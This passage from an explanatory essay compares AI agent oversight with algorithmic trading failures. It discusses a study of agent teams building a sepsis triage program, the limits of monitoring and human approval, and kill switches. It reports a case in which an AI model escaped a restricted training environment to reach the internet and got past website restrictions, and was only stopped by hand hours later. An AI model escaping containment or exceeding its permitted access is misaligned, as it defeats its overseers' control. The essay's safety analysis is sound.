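Breeden also said in her speech that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person check everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic. Trading firms stopped having people approve each order long ago, so their history is a fair guide to what agents might do in the same markets.

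AI safety researchers apply the comparison more widely. In 2018 Matthijs Maas used Perrow's normal accident theory to argue that even narrow AI systems could fail in ways that spread quickly and were hard to contain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, uses the 2010 Flash Crash as an example and sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The crash is good evidence that programs can do harm together even when each works as designed, but it is weaker evidence about a hospital or software company whose agents write code and answer messages rather than trade.

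### Nine agents and a hospital budget

Some of the best evidence from outside markets comes from an experiment on divided responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents (a project manager and eight coders) that all ran on the same model. They repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each set-up about 30 times.

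In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had it. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case meant death. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient, which is impossible. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of

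(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

Staying within the budget meant treating no more than 14 patients, so at least half of all the sepsis patients would die. The agents therefore had to trade off saving patients against limiting spending, and the teams left more patients untreated.

| Claude model | Drop in sepsis cases caught, team against single agent | Extra cases missed, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
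| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points | About 17 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | About 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | About 10 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | About 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | Fewer than 1 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap here. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, its gap was the smallest, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. An organization therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent or by testing the team on a different job.

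To find out what went wrong, the researchers had another model read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that the program would harm patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, averaged across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviors, the difference fell to 4 points, so the behaviors accounted for 84% of it.

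Citigroup had a similar problem when it tested its systems only one at a time. But people at trading firms also keep secrets and protect their bonuses. The agents had no rival teams and shared a folder, but dividing the job among them still made the result worse. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a coding agent that sticks to its own part is following instructions, and that agents can also do harm by acting outside their task on their own initiative.

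Letting the agents use a group chat or review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. Putting one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy added a written safety specification from the project manager, and on the sepsis task it brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Knight had nine people vouch for its controls, but none of them seems to have asked what would stop the router.

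The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so the experiment shows how teams handle a conflict between safety and cost, not how often they do harm in ordinary work. They tested only Claude models, and two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The 84% is a statistical association, and the runs in which agents tested the program may have differed in other ways. On the news task, the same behaviors explained much less of the gap. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which creates the same hindsight problem as in SEC orders. However, it had to support its judgments with quotations.

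### Fifty agents and one supervisor

Most agents act far more slowly than Knight's router, but one person may have to watch many of them. An employee at Alder who supervised 50 agents, each acting every 30 seconds, would have 0.6 seconds to consider each action. If Alder asked her to approve only the 1% of actions that looked sensitive, she would get one request a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day. Nearly all of them would be fine, so she would probably get used to clicking "yes", much as Citigroup's traders got used to dismissing pop-ups.

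Many AI assistants have controls of this kind, which block forbidden actions and prompt the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI says that checking individual actions is no longer enough when a model works alone for hours, days or weeks, because the checks can miss where the whole sequence is leading. Brokers have the same problem with small orders that add up to a large one, and they solve it with a position limit.

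Automatic monitoring can take over some of the watching, but it requires extra computing power. OpenAI's uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company in a hurry has a reason to cut back on monitoring, just as a trading firm has a reason to skip two weeks of documentation.

Agents can also leave an organization with code that no current employee wrote. At Alder, it took years of staff turnover before nobody could explain the 50-millisecond rule, but a team of agents can produce the same situation in an afternoon. In the experiment, each agent worked in its own conversation, and the others learned only what it put in a message or a file. An employee who opens the finished program may be the first person to read it.

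But agents can leave better records than people do. The researchers had saved a transcript of every agent's work, so they could check whether anyone had tested the sepsis program. Nothing the SEC published about Knight includes a comparable record of why its programmers moved the Power Peg counter in 2005. An organization that saves its agents' transcripts, models, and instructions may find it easier than Knight did to reconstruct a decision.

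### Where the comparison misleads

Trading is unusually easy to measure because every share has a price. A firm can add thousands of positions together and block new orders when the total gets too high. A $2 million limit could have stopped Knight's router even though nobody understood what it was doing. Where an agent spends money, a spending limit works in much the same way. Most other work, such as editing patient records, answering letters and changing code, has no such total, so an organization can limit how much an agent does but not how much harm it does. Alder could limit an agent to 500 e-mails a day, but one wrong e-mail to the pension fund might do more damage than the other 499 combined.

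Losing money also alerts a firm that something is wrong. By the next day, Knight knew roughly how much its failure had cost. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. There was no trading loss to reveal the problem, so somebody had to find it by examining what the agent had done.

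The closest trading case may therefore be Citadel, which marked orders incorrectly for five years without losing any money on them. If an organization expects its agents to fail as spectacularly as Knight's router did, it could miss an error like Citadel's.

Trading mistakes are also easier to undo. A firm can sell shares it didn't mean to buy, and exchanges sometimes cancel mistaken trades, as they did for Goldman Sachs, but nobody can take back a confidential document once strangers have copied it. Exchange orders also have to go through the exchange, which can halt them, while agents can act through e-mail, websites and company files. The market-wide switch that the Bank of England may study would not stop actions taken that way.

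A trading algorithm can do enormous damage, but it does nearly all of it by sending orders, so a tester can start with an absurd order and see what stops it. A general-purpose agent can do so many different things that no tester could think of every absurd one. The next model may also be able to do more, whereas Power Peg was dangerous after nine years out of use but had gained no new abilities in that time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that the company's safety arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Lessons from older industries may therefore go out of date quickly.

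Agents can also explain themselves in words, which no order router could do. These explanations are useful but may be wrong. The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said a model's reasoning doesn't always give an accurate picture of its motives.

Alder could check an agent's explanation by rerunning the decision. Suppose an agent replaced the router, stopped using an exchange at 10:40 and gave slow confirmations as the reason. The engineer could rerun the same situation many times with slow confirmations and many times with fast ones, because an agent may decide differently on each run. If it dropped the exchange in 27 of 30 runs with slow confirmations and 26 of 30 with fast ones, their speed probably had little to do with the decision. People leave things out of their explanations too, as the Alder trader did when he forgot two of his algorithm's inputs.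 But an agent's fluent explanation can persuade a manager to stop looking, which was not a risk with the router because it gave no explanations.

The comparison can also make agents look more dangerous than they are. A trading algorithm's orders take effect almost at once, but a contract that an agent drafts overnight does no harm until somebody sends it. Many organizations can hold an agent's work until a person or another program has checked it, while a market maker that waited would lose its business. Even trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to Breeden.

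These are strong objections to copying the trading industry's limits, but they do less to weaken its lessons about testing a whole system, recording the reasons for a decision, and giving someone the authority to fix what others have overlooked. These lessons don't depend on prices or exchanges, and the sepsis experiment supports the ones about testing and authority.

### Thirty-five seconds after the decision

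Kill switches allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system that tracks the research jobs running its models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene". OpenAI designed the models' output to stop if this system goes down, much as Tyler Capital decided to stop trading when it could no longer monitor its algorithms properly.

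Shutting down the router within thirty-five seconds of deciding to would have been a good result at Knight. The router would have made about 52,000 more trades in that time, and the firm would have lost about $6 million more at its average rate. But Knight's staff left the router running while they looked for the fault, so the delay before the order to stop mattered far more than how quickly the router could be shut off.

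OpenAI had a similar delay on 20 September 2026, before it announced the new system, when a model in a restricted training environment gained internet access. TechSpot published the times.

| What happened | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Monitoring raised an alert | Up to 15 minutes |
| A person acknowledged the alert | 3 minutes more |
| Somebody stopped the run by hand | About 2.5 hours more |

An automatic shutdown should have stopped the run much earlier, but it failed. If the person who acknowledged the alert had ordered a halt immediately and the new system had carried it out, the episode would have lasted less than 19 minutes. If the order had still come two and a half hours later, the new system would have made almost no difference.

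TechSpot gives no reason for the delay, but the person may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. The incident shows that someone can acknowledge an alert without acting on it. Alert overload can't fully explain the delay, since somebody responded within three minutes, much faster than Citigroup's monitoring teams did.

OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is a good trigger because a model in an offline environment should never be online, just as a router should never buy more shares than the customer ordered. The job can therefore be stopped before anyone finds the cause. But the September failure shows why a company also needs to test its automatic shutdown.

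Many harmful results don't have such an obvious trigger. A hospital that used one of the worse sepsis programs could turn it off in seconds, but only after somebody noticed it was missing cases. Stopping an agent can also leave work half done, like Alder's half-closed hedge. If an agent stops after moving 4,000 of 10,000 client records to a new system, staff need to know which ones it moved before anyone relies on either system.

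US lawmakers are pushing for AI kill switches, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. A law requiring only a kill switch would cover less than RTS 6, which also requires trading firms to plan when to use the switch and to test those plans.
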